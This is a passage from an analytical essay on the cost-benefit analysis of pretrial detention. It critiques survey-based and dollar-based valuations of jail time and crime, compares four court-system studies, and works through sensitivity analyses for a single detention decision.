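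The marginal cost of a jail day is the right figure for a single decision, but a reform that would let a county close a wing or avoid building a new jail saves an amount closer to the average cost. Baughman puts the cost of monitoring a released person at $9 a day. If an extra day in jail costs $20, releasing a person under supervision saves the public only about $11 a day.

A transfer moves money from one person to another without making society richer or poorer. When a detained person loses $10,041 in benefits, taxpayers keep $10,041. Society still loses something if a dollar does more good for the defendant than for a taxpayer. If it does one and a half times as much good, the net loss is worth about $5,000 to taxpayers. Yang accepts that an analyst should reduce the $10,041 because taxpayers keep the money, though the published sum includes all of it.

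By the same reasoning, a court estimating total harm shouldn't count some of Baughman's public costs. Taxpayers pay the $23 a day in welfare, but the family receives it. The $17 in lost tax is already part of the lost income, because a worker pays tax out of wages. A county can still count these items when estimating the effect on its own budget.

Together, these corrections lower the cost of detention from $288 a day to $152. Removing the tax and welfare rows brings it to $248, setting income at $20,000 a year brings it to $218, and using the marginal cost of jail brings it to $152. But that total still uses the bail-based value of freedom, $12 a day. Yang's upper figure of $140 covers freedom, lost earnings and the risk of injury. Replacing those three rows with it raises the total to about $210, which still excludes any losses after release. An analyst who corrects only the items that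 overstate the cost of detention, and keeps the bail-based value of freedom, will get an answer biased towards jail.

The last adjustment is for time served. Suppose a person spends 60 days in jail before trial and then gets a six-month sentence. If the judge subtracts the 60 days, the person spends no extra days in jail and the public pays for none. But the person also gets out 60 days earlier than if the whole sentence had come after trial, and may then commit the crimes that detention prevented. An analyst who leaves out the cost of those 60 days therefore has to leave out the benefit of preventing crime during them. The analyst still has to count losses caused by being jailed before trial, such as a guilty plea the person would not otherwise have made.

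Yang's figure of 14.4 days already allows for this because it is the change in total time behind bars, before and after trial. That works for a study of past cases, but a judge at a first appearance doesn't know whether the accused will be convicted and could apply the credit only by predicting the outcome. If the judge assigns almost no cost to 60 days in jail because a prison sentence is likely, the judge is applying the discount for probable guilt that Stevenson and Mayson reject.

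## Comparing time in jail with being a crime victim

Stevenson and Mayson ask people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a particular crime. This avoids dollar values, which are distorted by people's ability to pay. A court can use the answer directly in the rule. If a robbery is as bad as three days in jail, V is three days, and D is the number of days the accused would spend in jail.

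Stevenson and Mayson read the law as requiring detention to prevent more harm than it causes, with the accused person's suffering counted in full. Each respondent therefore imagines being both the detainee and the victim. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Stevenson and Mayson first called the method "Rawlsian cost-benefit analysis" and later renamed it relative harm valuation.

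### What the survey asked and what people answered

Stevenson describes the steps in a podcast, UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail, then what would be hard about being a crime victim. Next they chose between being the victim of a crime and spending a fixed time in jail, such as a burglary or a month in jail. Those who chose the month then compared the burglary with a longer stay, such as a year. After a few of these choices, respondents answered an open question about how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious non-sexual assault.

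Stevenson and Mayson considered asking respondents about other people, for example whether a month in jail for George is worse than a burglary for Maria. They expected respondents to assume that George had done something bad and to care less about him, which would have lowered the harm they assigned to his time in jail.

*Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (Carter, 2021) reproduces the spread of the answers. The last column of the table converts the answers for assault into the number of assaults that 30 days in jail would have to prevent, assuming every day in jail is equally bad.

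| Respondent | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault | Assaults that 30 days in jail must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day | 30 |
| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days | 6 |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month | 1 |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months | 0.17 |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years | 0.024 |

Different groups of respondents gave similar median answers about how bad jail is, which Stevenson describes as a lot of agreement, but individual answers varied widely. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson report that nearly a third of respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and that another third had been crime victims or had a loved one who had. The medians in both groups, and among people with both kinds of experience, were almost the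 same as the overall medians, and they varied little by race, gender or social class. Across the whole sample, however, the 90th-percentile answer for assault was more than a thousand times the 10th-percentile answer.

### From the answers to a threshold

At the median, a month in jail is as bad as one serious assault, ten robberies or thirty burglaries. A court could therefore justify jailing someone for 30 days only if it expected that person to commit at least one serious assault, or equivalent other crimes, in that time. For a two-week detention, Stevenson and Mayson put the threshold at a 50% chance of a serious assault during those two weeks. Both thresholds imply the same rate of offending, about one serious assault a month, so a shorter detention is no easier to justify.

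No risk score identifies such people. The COMPAS figure mentioned earlier comes from *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), which followed people released from jail before trial. Of the 578 whom COMPAS rated high risk for violence, 2.5% were arrested for a violent offence within a month, compared with 0.7% of those rated low risk. At the high-risk group's rate, preventing one such arrest would require detaining forty people for a month, a figure Pollanen calls the "number needed to detain". By the median answer, those detentions would do forty times as much harm as they prevent.

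The 2.5% is a rough estimate because it represents only about 14 people. With sampling error alone, the true number needed to detain could be anywhere from about 25 to 65. A longer follow-up does not strengthen the case for detention. Within three months, 4.4% of the high-risk group were arrested for a violent crime, and within a year, 12.5% of those followed that long were. Jailing everyone for the whole period would take 68 months of jail for each person arrested for a violent crime over three months, and 96 months over a year, so detention prevents the most violence per day in the first month.

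The comparison also treats every violent arrest as a serious assault, which favours detention. In the New Mexico data described earlier, 5% of released felony defendants were charged with a new violent crime, but only 3% with a violent felony. Counting less serious crimes adds little to the case for detention. COMPAS has a separate scale for any new offence, and 13.2% of the people in its top band were arrested again within a month. Even if all those arrests had been for robbery, jailing a hundred of these people for a month would have meant 3,000 days in jail to prevent harm equal to about 40 days in jail.

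Counting unreported and repeat offences strengthens the case for detention. If the police hear of half of all serious assaults and make an arrest in half of those cases, each arrest represents four assaults, and the court prevents one assault for every ten people it jails for a month. Even with this correction, detention at the median still does ten times as much harm as it prevents. It would reach the threshold only if each person arrested for violence had committed forty serious assaults in the month.

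### Whether people can judge harms they haven't experienced

Most respondents were guessing about at least one of the two experiences. Stevenson and Mayson can reply that people who knew more about jail or crime gave almost the same answers. This evidence is useful but weaker than it sounds, because someone whose brother was in jail counts as having experience of jail.

The order of the questions could also have influenced the answers. The median answer for assault is exactly one month, which was also one of the jail stays in the fixed choices, so some respondents may have picked a number close to one they had just seen.

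An independent survey by Bambauer and Roth (2021), reported in *From Damage Caps to Decarceration*, makes this less worrying. They wanted to know when criminal sentences become excessive compared with the harm of the crime. They gave each respondent one of three accounts of life in prison: a prisoner's published log, a description by a formerly incarcerated research assistant, or a three-minute video a prisoner filmed on a phone. Respondents then read about one crime and stated the longest time they would spend in prison to avoid it. The question did not suggest a unit of time.

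For an attack with a baseball bat that caused temporary blindness and required surgery, the median answer was one month and the 75th percentile was six months. Both figures match Stevenson and Mayson's results. For a punch that left a bruise, the median was ten minutes. For the theft of an $800 camera from an empty house, the median respondent would not spend any time in prison. If the resident was in the backyard, the median was an hour.

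The answers did not depend significantly on which account of prison people had received. But Bambauer and Roth discarded nearly half of their 1,200 responses because people failed an attention check, which left 641. The zero for burglary is also hard to accept as a measure of harm. Losing an $800 camera is surely worse than one minute in a cell, so some people were probably refusing the trade or thinking of what it would mean to go to prison at all. Such answers lower the median and matter most for minor crimes.

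People's views about justice may also affect their answers. Bambauer and Roth describe a 2015 study in which Scurich split respondents by whether they thought it worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. In the first group, the median respondent would rather be violently assaulted five times than spend one day in prison. In the second, the median respondent would spend thirty days in prison to avoid one assault. The two groups' answers differ by a factor of 150. The groups are unlikely to differ that much in how they would experience prison or an assault, so at least some respondents were probably expressing a view about the justice system.

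Bambauer and Roth also found that women were less willing than men to accept prison time, while Stevenson and Mayson found no clear gender difference. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, the four researchers concede that people may be bad at imagining unfamiliar experiences, and that whose perceptions should count is debatable. They add that others have since used the method to study police stops and arrests, involuntary hospital stays and false accusations, and that many respondents again preferred to be the victim of a crime.

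### The median or the average

Cost-benefit analysis normally adds up everyone's harm, which means using the average. When a few people give very large answers, the average can be far above the median. Even if every answer for assault were as low as the percentiles allow, the average would be about 164 days, more than five times the median. The true average could be much higher, because the percentiles don't show how large the top tenth of answers are. A court using the average would therefore need at most an 18% chance of a serious assault to justify 30 days in jail.

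Using the average answer instead of the median could reverse the conclusion that almost nobody is dangerous enough to detain. If each violent arrest represents four serious assaults, detaining people in the top COMPAS group prevents one assault for every ten months of jail. An average answer of ten months would then be enough to justify detention, and the percentiles are consistent with an average that high.

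There is a good argument for using the median, though. The same answers can be converted into the number of assaults that would be as bad as a month in jail. Someone who equates an assault with one day in jail, for example, equates a month with thirty assaults. The average of these numbers is more than four, so the average now makes detention harder to justify than the median does. Averaging jail time per assault is right if jail is equally bad for everyone and people differ only in how much an assault would hurt them, while averaging assaults per month in jail is right if assaults are equally bad for everyone and people differ in how they would bear jail. The survey can't distinguish these cases, but the median gives the same answer in both.

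The highest answers also look unreliable. The 90th percentile is two months for a burglary but only one month for a robbery, although a robbery is usually worse. In Bambauer and Roth's survey, even the 95th percentile for the baseball bat attack was 31 months, below Stevenson and Mayson's 90th percentile of 42 months. The median is therefore the better starting point, but a court should be less confident in it than the forty-to-one comparison suggests.

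### Murder, rape and costs to the public

The survey left out murder, rape and domestic violence. Stevenson and Mayson think it would be meaningless to ask how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, since nearly everyone would accept a lifetime there. They say a court could still apply their results to these crimes by making an assumption about how much worse these crimes are than those in the survey.

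For rape, a court could use the ratio from Baughman's dollar totals, in which a rape costs about twice as much as an aggravated assault. A rape would then be as bad as two months in jail, and a 50% chance of one within a month would justify a month's detention. If being murdered is as bad as forty years in jail, or 480 months, a 1 in 480 chance of a murder within the month would justify the same detention.

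The average defendant is well below that threshold. In New Mexico, about one in a thousand released felony defendants was charged with a new first-degree felony while the case was open. If those cases lasted four months and every such charge was for murder, the monthly risk was about 1 in 4,000. But someone eight or nine times as likely to kill as the average felony defendant would be above the threshold, so leaving murder out removes the best remaining reason to detain a few people. No score can measure such small risks reliably, but a judge may have better evidence, such as a loaded gun and a message threatening to use it that night. Stevenson and Mayson accept that the facts of a case can sometimes show enough risk to justify detention.

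The survey also measures only the harm to the detainee and the crime victim, leaving out neighbours' fear of crime, the cost of police and jails, and the effects on the detainee's family. Stevenson and Mayson reply that both jail and crime have such wider effects, and they don't expect including them to change the main result. This reply is convincing for the median survey response. If wider harms such as fear doubled the total harm of an assault, in line with Cook and Ludwig's results for gun violence, the threshold for a month in jail would halve to a 50% chance of an assault, which is still twenty times the rate of violent arrest in the top COMPAS group.

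### Whether the accused person's suffering may count for less

Courts jail far more people than these thresholds would allow. Stevenson and Mayson suspect this is mainly because judges, lawmakers and the public give less weight to the suffering of accused people than to that of possible victims. People may believe that anyone under arrest has forfeited the right to liberty, or may care less about defendants because so many are poor and Black. They may also assume that time in jail before trial will count toward a later sentence.

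The hardest reason to dismiss is that accused people are partly to blame for the risk they pose. Stevenson and Mayson think this conflicts with the ban on punishment before trial, but they don't resolve it.

To justify detention by risk score alone, a court would have to discount the detainee's suffering to an extreme degree. For the top COMPAS group, using the median answer and counting one assault per violent arrest, it would have to give a month of the detainee's suffering less than one fortieth the weight of a month of anyone else's. If each arrest represents four assaults, the weight would still have to be below one tenth. Few people who think an accused person's suffering should count somewhat less would accept those weights if a court stated them openly.

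A credible threat is different. Suppose a man has told his former partner he will attack her, and the court estimates a 30% chance of a serious assault within two weeks. If his suffering counts in full, the threshold for jailing him for two weeks is 47%, so he goes free. If it counts for half, the threshold is 23% and he stays in jail. Many people would choose jail, and they could do so without being confused about the harms. They may give his suffering less weight because he created the danger by making the threat, while she did nothing to deserve it.

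That argument covers only people who have done something to create the danger, not a defendant whose score is high because of youth and an old record. A court could require proof of the threat at the detention hearing. But even for the man who made the threat, a court that gives his suffering less weight because he did wrong comes close to punishing him before trial. The threat also raises the estimated risk, and if the chance of an assault were 60%, the court could detain him while still giving his suffering full weight.

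Others think the law should not weigh a defendant's liberty this way at all. In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) argues that bail reformers and scholars have focused on danger and neglected the constitutional rights that require release, and so have come to treat detention as the default. Stevenson and Mayson do not defend this weighing as the best policy either.

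## Cost-benefit accounts of whole court systems

Four teams of researchers have added up the costs and benefits of detention over thousands of cases to see whether a court system jails too many people. All four favour releasing more people, but the estimated gain per person is about $300 in one study and as much as $100,000 in another. The estimates differ mostly because the teams chose to count different costs and benefits.

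### Felony defendants in large counties

Baughman used a federal sample of 132,865 felony defendants from the 75 largest US counties between 1990 and 2006. Judges had released 62% of them and detained the rest. She estimated each person's chance of a new arrest for each of 16 felonies, based on the type of charge, age, criminal record, year and county. To get the cost of release, she multiplied each chance by the cost of that crime, then added the costs of missed hearings, undetected felonies and monitoring. To get the cost of detention, she multiplied her estimate of the daily cost of jail by the number of days until the case ended.

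On average, detention cost $40,300 and release cost $19,500. If judges had always chosen the cheaper option for each person, they would have released half of the people they detained and detained a fifth of those they released. Nearly a third of all decisions would have changed, but the share of people detained would have fallen only from 38% to 31%.

Baughman overstates how much always choosing the cheaper option would save, because she scores each decision against its opposite. If detention costs $25,000 and release costs $20,000, she records a $5,000 loss for detaining the person and a $5,000 gain for releasing them. Switching from detention to release then looks like a $10,000 improvement, though it saves only $5,000. By this measure, the improvement over judges' decisions is about $15,300 per defendant. Her own figures for direct costs show a saving of half that, $7,644.

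The same doubling affects Baughman's best-known result, a saving of $78 billion from a simpler rule under which courts would jail only people aged 24 or under who were arrested for a violent felony, about 10% of defendants. The rule would lower the detention rate by 28 percentage points, a cut of nearly three quarters, though Baughman calls it 28% fewer detentions. The direct saving is $3,813 per defendant, but she uses $7,624. Her total also implies about 10 million felony arrests a year, while Brookings' *The economic costs of pretrial detention* puts the number of people arrested for all offences at just over 10 million. If a quarter of those arrests were for felonies, the rule would save about $9.5 billion.

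She also says courts could make this cut without statistical risk to the public. But her calculation compares total costs, not numbers of crimes, so a policy could lower total costs while allowing more crime.

Baughman's result depends mainly on the daily cost of jail, multiplied over several months. The corrections described earlier cut that daily cost by about half, which would bring the average cost of detention down to roughly the average cost of release. She also had to assume that judges knew nothing important about defendants beyond what the federal data recorded. In support, she notes that detention rates for similar crimes vary widely between counties. This is weak evidence, because a strict county and a lenient one can both be good at picking out the more dangerous defendants.

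### Marginal defendants in Philadelphia and Miami

Yang asked the narrower question of what society gains or loses when a court detains a marginal defendant. She took most of her estimates from the Philadelphia and Miami-Dade study described earlier. The last row of the table shows her result recalculated without murder.

| Cost of detaining one marginal defendant | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
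|---|---|---|
| Lost freedom, earnings and benefits, and jail costs | $29,447 | $31,304 |
| Missed court dates prevented | −$185 | −$185 |
| Change in crime, before and after the case ends | $26,123 | $70,104 |
| **Net cost** | **$55,385** | **$101,223** |
| Net cost without murder | about $18,800 | about −$2,800 |

Yang attributes the large loss from detention mainly to the effect of a conviction on work and to the low cost of catching people who miss court. But crime makes up nearly half of the lower estimate of the loss and more than two thirds of the upper one, and all of that share comes from murder. Without murder, the balance at the higher crime prices slightly favours detention.

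This is compatible with the finding by Dobbie and colleagues, whose data Yang used, that detention has no net effect on future crime. In Yang's estimates, detention changes the total cost of offences while leaving their number almost the same. For every hundred people detained, the estimates imply about 27 more drug counts and one more murder count, but roughly 30 fewer counts of robbery, assault, burglary and other crimes.

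If detention had no effect on the cost of crime, the net loss would be about $29,000 to $31,000, nearly all of it in lifetime earnings and benefits. Yang calls her estimates speculative and suggests using them as a break-even test. To pass, detaining marginal defendants would need to have unmeasured benefits, such as deterring other people from crime, worth at least $55,385 per defendant. That figure is imprecise because it depends on the imprecise murder estimate.

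### Lower-level charges in Oregon

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Pretrial Release in Oregon* (Weinerman and McAlister, 2020), written for the state's Criminal Justice Commission, estimates the costs and benefits of a reform. Under the reform, courts would grant supervised release after three days to people facing lower-level charges, including drug offences, theft, most burglaries, and misdemeanours not committed against a person. The analysis excludes domestic violence cases.

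The analysts modeled the reform's effect on 46,930 cases filed in 2018. It would free about 9,100 people whom courts would otherwise have held until their cases ended, and about 22,200 others would go free sooner. To predict new crime and missed hearings, the analysts used 118,646 cases from 2017 to 2019 in which the accused had been released. They calculated separate rates for 128 groups, defined by the size of the local jail, the risk score and the most serious charge. But they published the net benefit only by jail size, so their results do not show whether the benefits of release exceed the costs for high-risk people or for any particular charge.

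| Effect of the reform | Millions of 2019 dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Jail costs avoided | +260.9 |
| Supervision | −139.8 |
| Police, courts and prison for new crimes | −67.9 |
| Missed court dates | −2.4 |
| Jobs and housing kept | +52.9 |
| Harm to victims and other costs of crime | −35.5 |
| **Net benefit** | **+68.2** |

The result depends on the savings in jail costs, which Weinerman and McAlister value at the average cost of $116.57 a day. The reform would break even at about $86 a day. At a marginal cost one-fifth of the average, it would lose about $140 million, but the average is the better guide for a change this large.

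The implied number of jail days avoided seems too high. At $116.57 per day, saving $260.9 million a year would mean avoiding about 2.2 million jail days, or holding about 6,100 fewer people at any one time. Oregon has about 1.3% of the US population, and a proportional share of the 450,700 unconvicted people in US jails would be about 5,900. Limiting detention for lower-level charges could hardly free that many people. A likely explanation, which the analysts acknowledge as a flaw, is that the court data did not record jail stays, so it did not distinguish people whom police had cited and sent home from people held until their cases ended. Weinerman and McAlister removed the most minor charges to reduce this problem, but they may still have counted savings from jail days that nobody served.

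They counted harm to victims only for crimes that would lead to a conviction, which understates the harm. If three crimes happened for every conviction, the harm would rise by $71 million, enough to cancel the net benefit. But they also applied the full rate of new crime to people whom courts would have released later anyway, which overstates the increase in crime.

Counties with small jails lost $4.4 million on net. The analysts predicted 0.7 additional murders in these counties, at a cost of $7.1 million to victims and others. Without that cost, the counties would have gained about $2.8 million. The prediction is based on so few cases that it is poor evidence for treating small counties differently.

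Weinerman and McAlister list several other weaknesses in their analysis. They took the cost of supervision from Washington State and the cost of jail from a national survey. They assumed that people in jail, if released, would behave like released people with the same risk level and type of charge. They left out later crime, harm to children and lost health insurance. They also warn that governments could not cut the $68 million from their budgets.

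### Days in jail in Bernalillo County

Severson, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release in Bernalillo County*, studied about 16,500 felony cases from July 2017 to March 2022 in which the defendant spent some time free before the case ended. Half of the defendants left jail within two days, and the average stay was ten days. The table shows outcomes after stays of different lengths. Its last two columns cover a smaller group of about 11,500 people.

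| Days in jail | Missed court | New crime before the case ended | Median days free before the case ended | New crime within 18 months after the case | New violent crime within 18 months after the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 14% | 49 | 46% | 17% |
| 2–3 | 16% | 17% | 49 | 48% | 18% |
| 4–7 | 22% | 22% | 60 | 47% | 22% |
| 8–14 | 26% | 25% | 85 | 50% | 24% |
| 15–30 | 41% | 34% | 119 | 61% | 28% |
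| 31 or more | 31% | 28% | 123 | 51% | 23% |

Courts held riskier people for longer, an average of 21 days for those with the top risk score and four for those with the lowest. People with longer stays also had more time to offend before their cases ended. After adjusting for these and other differences, Severson and colleagues found 46% higher odds of new crime before the case ended for people held 15 to 30 days than for those held one day, but no clear difference for those held more than a month. If jail itself caused the increase, we would expect the longest stays to be at least as harmful, so the pattern probably reflects something about who stays in jail for two to four weeks. The figures for crime after the case ended have a further problem, because the researchers could not account for time then spent in prison.

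They also conclude that stays of 4 to 30 days are associated with less violent crime after the case, which contradicts their own data. They seem to have read their model's raw coefficients as odds ratios. The coefficients can't be odds ratios, because several are negative. The coefficient of 0.4 for a stay of 15 to 30 days means that the odds of later violent crime were about 50% higher, which is consistent with the table above.

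Severson and colleagues based their cost comparison on 4,953 people who had spent at least three days in jail and then had no missed hearing or new crime before their case ended. Releasing them after two days would have saved about $260,000 a year, with an average of $288 and a median of $35 per person. The savings are small because, by their estimate, an extra day in jail costs the county only about $21, a fifth of the average cost, and supervision costs $8.

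This comparison covers only public spending and puts no value on freedom, lost earnings or crime. It also uses hindsight to select people who stayed out of trouble, which a judge can't know on the second day. Even among people with the lowest risk score, 15% missed court or had a new charge, and among those with the highest score, 51% did. A policy that a court could use would also release some people who then missed court or had a new charge, and the county would have to count the crimes they committed.

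### Why the results differ

| | Baughman | Yang | Weinerman and McAlister | Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Felony defendants in 75 large counties, 1990–2006 | Marginal defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade | Lower-level defendants in Oregon, 2018 | Felony defendants in Bernalillo County who had no new crime or missed hearing |
| A day of freedom | About $12 | $11 to $140 | Not counted | Not counted |
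| Lost earnings | $85 a day, in jail only | $18,960 over a lifetime | $1,042 per person | Not counted |
| A day in jail, cost to the public | $86 | $20 | $117 | $21 |
| Crime before the case ends | Counted | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Crime after the case ends | Not counted | Counted | Not counted | Measured, but not priced |
| Result | Always choosing the cheaper option saves $7,644 per defendant | Detention loses $55,385 to $101,223 per person | Release gains $68 million a year | Release saves $288 per person |
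| Main driver | Daily cost of detention over several months | Murder, then lifetime earnings | Avoided jail costs | Small gap between jail and supervision costs |

Yang's estimate depends heavily on which items she counted. If she had counted only the cost of running the jail, detention would have lost $288 per person, which happens to equal the average saving in Bernalillo County. The rest of the loss she found comes from harms that Severson and colleagues left out.

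The value placed on freedom makes a similar difference to the Oregon estimate. Weinerman and McAlister assign no value to the 2.2 million days of freedom gained by people who would otherwise have been in jail. Valuing each day at $12 would add $27 million to the reform's benefit. Using Yang's upper figure of $140 would add $313 million, though part of that would overlap with earnings already in the total.

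Estimates of lost earnings differ mainly because they cover different periods. Yang and the Oregon analysts both drew on the study by Dobbie and colleagues, but Yang extended the loss over a working life. Because they share a source, their results are not independent evidence for release. If the effect of detention on work is overestimated, both results are too favourable to release.

Baughman's study and Oregon's both leave out later crime, which probably makes detention look better than it is. Both also use the behaviour of people whom judges released to predict what detained people would do if released, which may make release look too safe. Nobody has measured both errors in the same court system, so it isn't clear which is larger.

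### From a system to a single case

Baughman's main figures are averages over everyone, or over everyone in jail, while Yang's apply only to people on whom judges would disagree. Both kinds of result can be correct even when they support different conclusions about detention. Suppose a court detains 100 people. Detaining each of the 20 whom a more lenient judge would release does $20,000 more harm than good. Detaining each of the other 80 does $5,000 more good than harm, so the average net benefit is zero. A legislature would gain nothing by ending detention altogether, but it could save $400,000 by releasing only the 20.

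After that release, the next people in line for release would be more dangerous, so the result for marginal defendants would no longer apply. Wolfers raises this objection to using evidence about marginal defendants to argue for ending cash bail, in a comment on a later paper by Dobbie and Yang.

Changing a whole system also has effects that no single decision has. Baughman points out that if a formula tied detention to the charge, prosecutors might choose charges to get the result they wanted, and people who expected to stay in jail might plead guilty sooner. Miller (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, reasons that if employers avoid people with convictions only because they expect them to be worse workers, they might hire someone else instead, and total employment need not fall. The lost earnings that Yang counts would then be a real loss to the defendant but partly a gain to another worker.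 Miller thinks employers worry more about legal risk. Part of the evidence is that employment fell in counties where detention rose, though Miller accepts that detention may not have caused the fall.

Some costs are visible only when they are added up. The Oregon analysts predicted about 2,400 extra crimes a year that would lead to a conviction, including 14 rapes and 34 aggravated assaults. Officials need that figure to plan police work and help for victims. Wheeler notes that this kind of forecast assumes the number of arrests and the mix of risks will stay the same.

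A judge with one defendant in court can't use any of these totals directly. Suppose a woman in Oregon faces a theft charge, has a job, and has just threatened to stab a witness. The state's $68 million gain covers thousands of people, most of whom made no threats, and it includes savings from closing jail wings that will stay open whatever happens to her. Yang's result doesn't settle her case either, because even a lenient judge might detain her after such a threat. The judge needs to estimate the chance that she will carry out the threat, the harm if she does, and the harm jail would do to her. If she had made no threat, detaining her could be a mistake even if the average detention in the system was worthwhile.

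## How the decision moves with the inputs

Suppose a court must decide whether to jail a man for the 30 days before his trial. If released, he has a 10% chance of committing one robbery in that time, and jail would prevent it. Stevenson and Mayson open their article with the same tradeoff, jailing ten people for 30 days each to prevent one armed robbery.

At the $347 a day that Babii and colleagues derived from Baughman's figures, detaining him for 30 days costs $10,410. Baughman puts the total cost of a robbery at $48,589, so releasing him, with a 10% chance that he commits one, has an expected cost of $4,859. His risk is below the break-even probability of 21%, so the court should release him, which saves an expected $5,551.

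Any of these numbers could be wrong. In a sensitivity analysis, the court varies them within plausible limits and checks whether the decision changes.

### One input at a time

The break-even probability depends heavily on the price assigned to a robbery. Baughman's low estimate, $12,523, raises it to 83%, and her high estimate, $364,898, lowers it to 3%. The cost of detention matters about as much. If a county counted only the $20 a day it spends on one more prisoner, 30 days would cost $600 and the break-even probability would be about 1%. A man with a 10% risk would go free under the low robbery estimate but stay in jail under the high estimate or the $20-a-day detention cost.

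The table changes each input in turn and leaves the others at their starting values. A negative saving means that detention is cheaper.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Saving from release over that range | Decision changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a robbery | $48,589 | $12,523 to $364,898 | $9,158 to −$26,080 | $104,100 |
| Cost of 30 days in jail | $10,410 | $600 to $29,370 | −$4,259 to $24,511 | $4,859 |
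| Chance of a robbery | 10% | 5% to 20% | $7,981 to $692 | 21% |
| Chance of a murder | 0 | 0 to 0.1% | $5,551 to −$5,203 | 0.05% |
| Later robberies caused per 100 people detained | 0 | 1 to 23 | $6,037 to $16,726 | −11 |

The top figure for jail includes Yang's $18,960 estimate of lost lifetime earnings. The range for later robberies is the confidence interval for later arrests in Philadelphia and Miami, with every arrest treated as a robbery.

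The last column is the most useful, because a court can often tell whether the true value is above or below a number without knowing it exactly. For robbery, the court only has to decide whether the crime does more than $104,100 of harm. The RAND and NORC estimates are well below that, and only the high estimate, which seems to describe armed robbery, is above it. So if any robbery the man committed would probably involve a gun, the court has a reason to jail him that it would not have if he were more likely to snatch a bag.

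The cost of jail is harder to settle. The court would detain the man if a day in jail costs less than $162 and release him if it costs more. Baughman's corrected daily cost was $152 with a day of freedom valued at $12, and about $210 with Yang's upper figure, so the decision depends on what the court thinks a day of freedom is worth.

The case against detention is much stronger when the harm of a crime is measured in jail time, as in Stevenson and Mayson's survey. The median respondent thought a robbery was as bad as three days in jail, so 30 days are as bad as ten robberies. Even if the man were certain to commit a robbery, the court could justify jailing him for only three days. At the dollar prices, a robbery is as bad as 140 days in jail. The two methods differ by a factor of almost 50, more than the gap between the lowest and highest dollar prices for a robbery.

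### Murder, later crime and errors in the risk

Suppose the man also has a 0.1% chance of committing a murder during the 30 days. At Baughman's price of $10,754,332 per murder, that chance alone has an expected cost of $10,754, more than the whole cost of jailing him. The table adds this risk and then two further changes, one after another.

| Change | Expected cost of release | Cost of detention | Cheaper option |
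|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery only | $4,859 | $10,410 | Release |
| Add a 0.1% chance of murder | $15,613 | $10,410 | Detention |
| Add ten later robberies per 100 people detained | $15,613 | $15,269 | Detention, by $344 |
| Lower the chance of robbery from 10% to 9% | $15,127 | $15,269 | Release, by $142 |

In the last two rows, a difference of one percentage point in robbery risk decides whether he goes to jail, and no risk score is that precise. The decision is even more sensitive to the murder estimate. Without counting later crime, a murder risk of about 1 in 1,900 is enough to justify detention. The average felony defendant in New Mexico had a monthly risk of at most about 1 in 4,000, and no score can reliably tell those two risks apart.

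The third row is also inconsistent about murder. It includes the murders that jail might prevent, but the later crimes caused by jail are all assumed to be robberies. If those crimes included murders in the same proportion, one for every hundred robberies, the cost of detention would rise by another $10,754, to $26,023. With the robbery risk back at 10%, release would be cheaper by $10,410, the full cost of jailing him, because detention would prevent ten robberies per hundred people and cause ten, and the murders would also cancel out. An analyst who includes murder on one side of the comparison should include it on the other, or explain why the later crimes would be less serious.

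Including the risk of murder may not change the decision either when harms are measured in jail time. If being murdered is as bad as 40 years in jail, as in the earlier illustration, a 0.1% chance of it is as bad as about 14.6 days in jail. Adding the robbery risk brings the total to just under 15 days, only half the length of the detention. The decision would change if being murdered were as bad as about 80 years in jail, and many people would accept that it is.

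Uncertainty about a defendant's risk does not always change the decision. The expected cost of release rises linearly with the risk, so a court that thinks 5% and 15% equally likely should act as if the risk were 10%. But if scores are consistently twice the real risk, the court will jail people whose real risk is only half the break-even probability, and averaging over many defendants will not correct this bias.

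### Changing several inputs together

An analyst has to change inputs together as well as one at a time, because changing only one can hide how much it matters. In the first table, the later-crime effect never changed the decision, because the court was already releasing the man and the effect only counts against detention. Once murder was included, the same effect cancelled nearly all of detention's advantage.

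The simplest way is a grid of break-even probabilities:

| Cost of 30 days in jail | Robbery at $12,523 | Robbery at $48,589 | Robbery at $364,898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600: running the jail only | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $6,300: $210 a day | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| $10,410: $347 a day | 83% | 21% | 3% |
| $29,370: $347 a day plus lifetime earnings | 235% | 60% | 8% |

A man with a 10% risk stays in jail in six of the table's twelve cells. That share depends on which rows and columns the analyst chose, and adding another low jail cost would raise it, so it doesn't mean that detention has a 50% chance of being right. The same caution applies to computer simulations that draw thousands of random values from each range and count how often detention is cheaper, because their percentages are only as reliable as the ranges and the assumed odds of each value.

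The top row leaves out everything the detained man loses, while the two higher robbery prices include what the victim suffers. A court that counts harm to both people should therefore start by dropping that row. In the nine cells left, detention is cheaper only in the three with the highest robbery price. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what kind of robbery he might commit, which the court can investigate.

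If the later crimes that detention causes were as serious as the crime it prevents, a ten-point effect would add ten percentage points to the break-even probability in every cell. No break-even probability would then be below 10%, so the court would release the man whatever the prices. But if the later crimes were thefts at $3,906 each, the effect would add less than one point in the middle column and would not change the decision in any cell. For this man, knowing what kinds of crime detention causes would be more useful than having a more exact price for a day in jail.

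For any set of plausible values, every defendant falls into one of three groups: people the court would detain under all of them, people it would release under all of them, and people for whom the decision depends on the values. In the nine cells above, the break-even probability ranges from 2% to more than 100%, so no risk is high enough for the court to detain someone under all nine, and only people with a risk below 2% would be released under all nine. If the court knows that any robbery would be unarmed and leaves out lifetime earnings, the range narrows to between 13% and 21% (the middle column), and the court can decide most cases without settling the exact cost of jail.

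### How many decisions change

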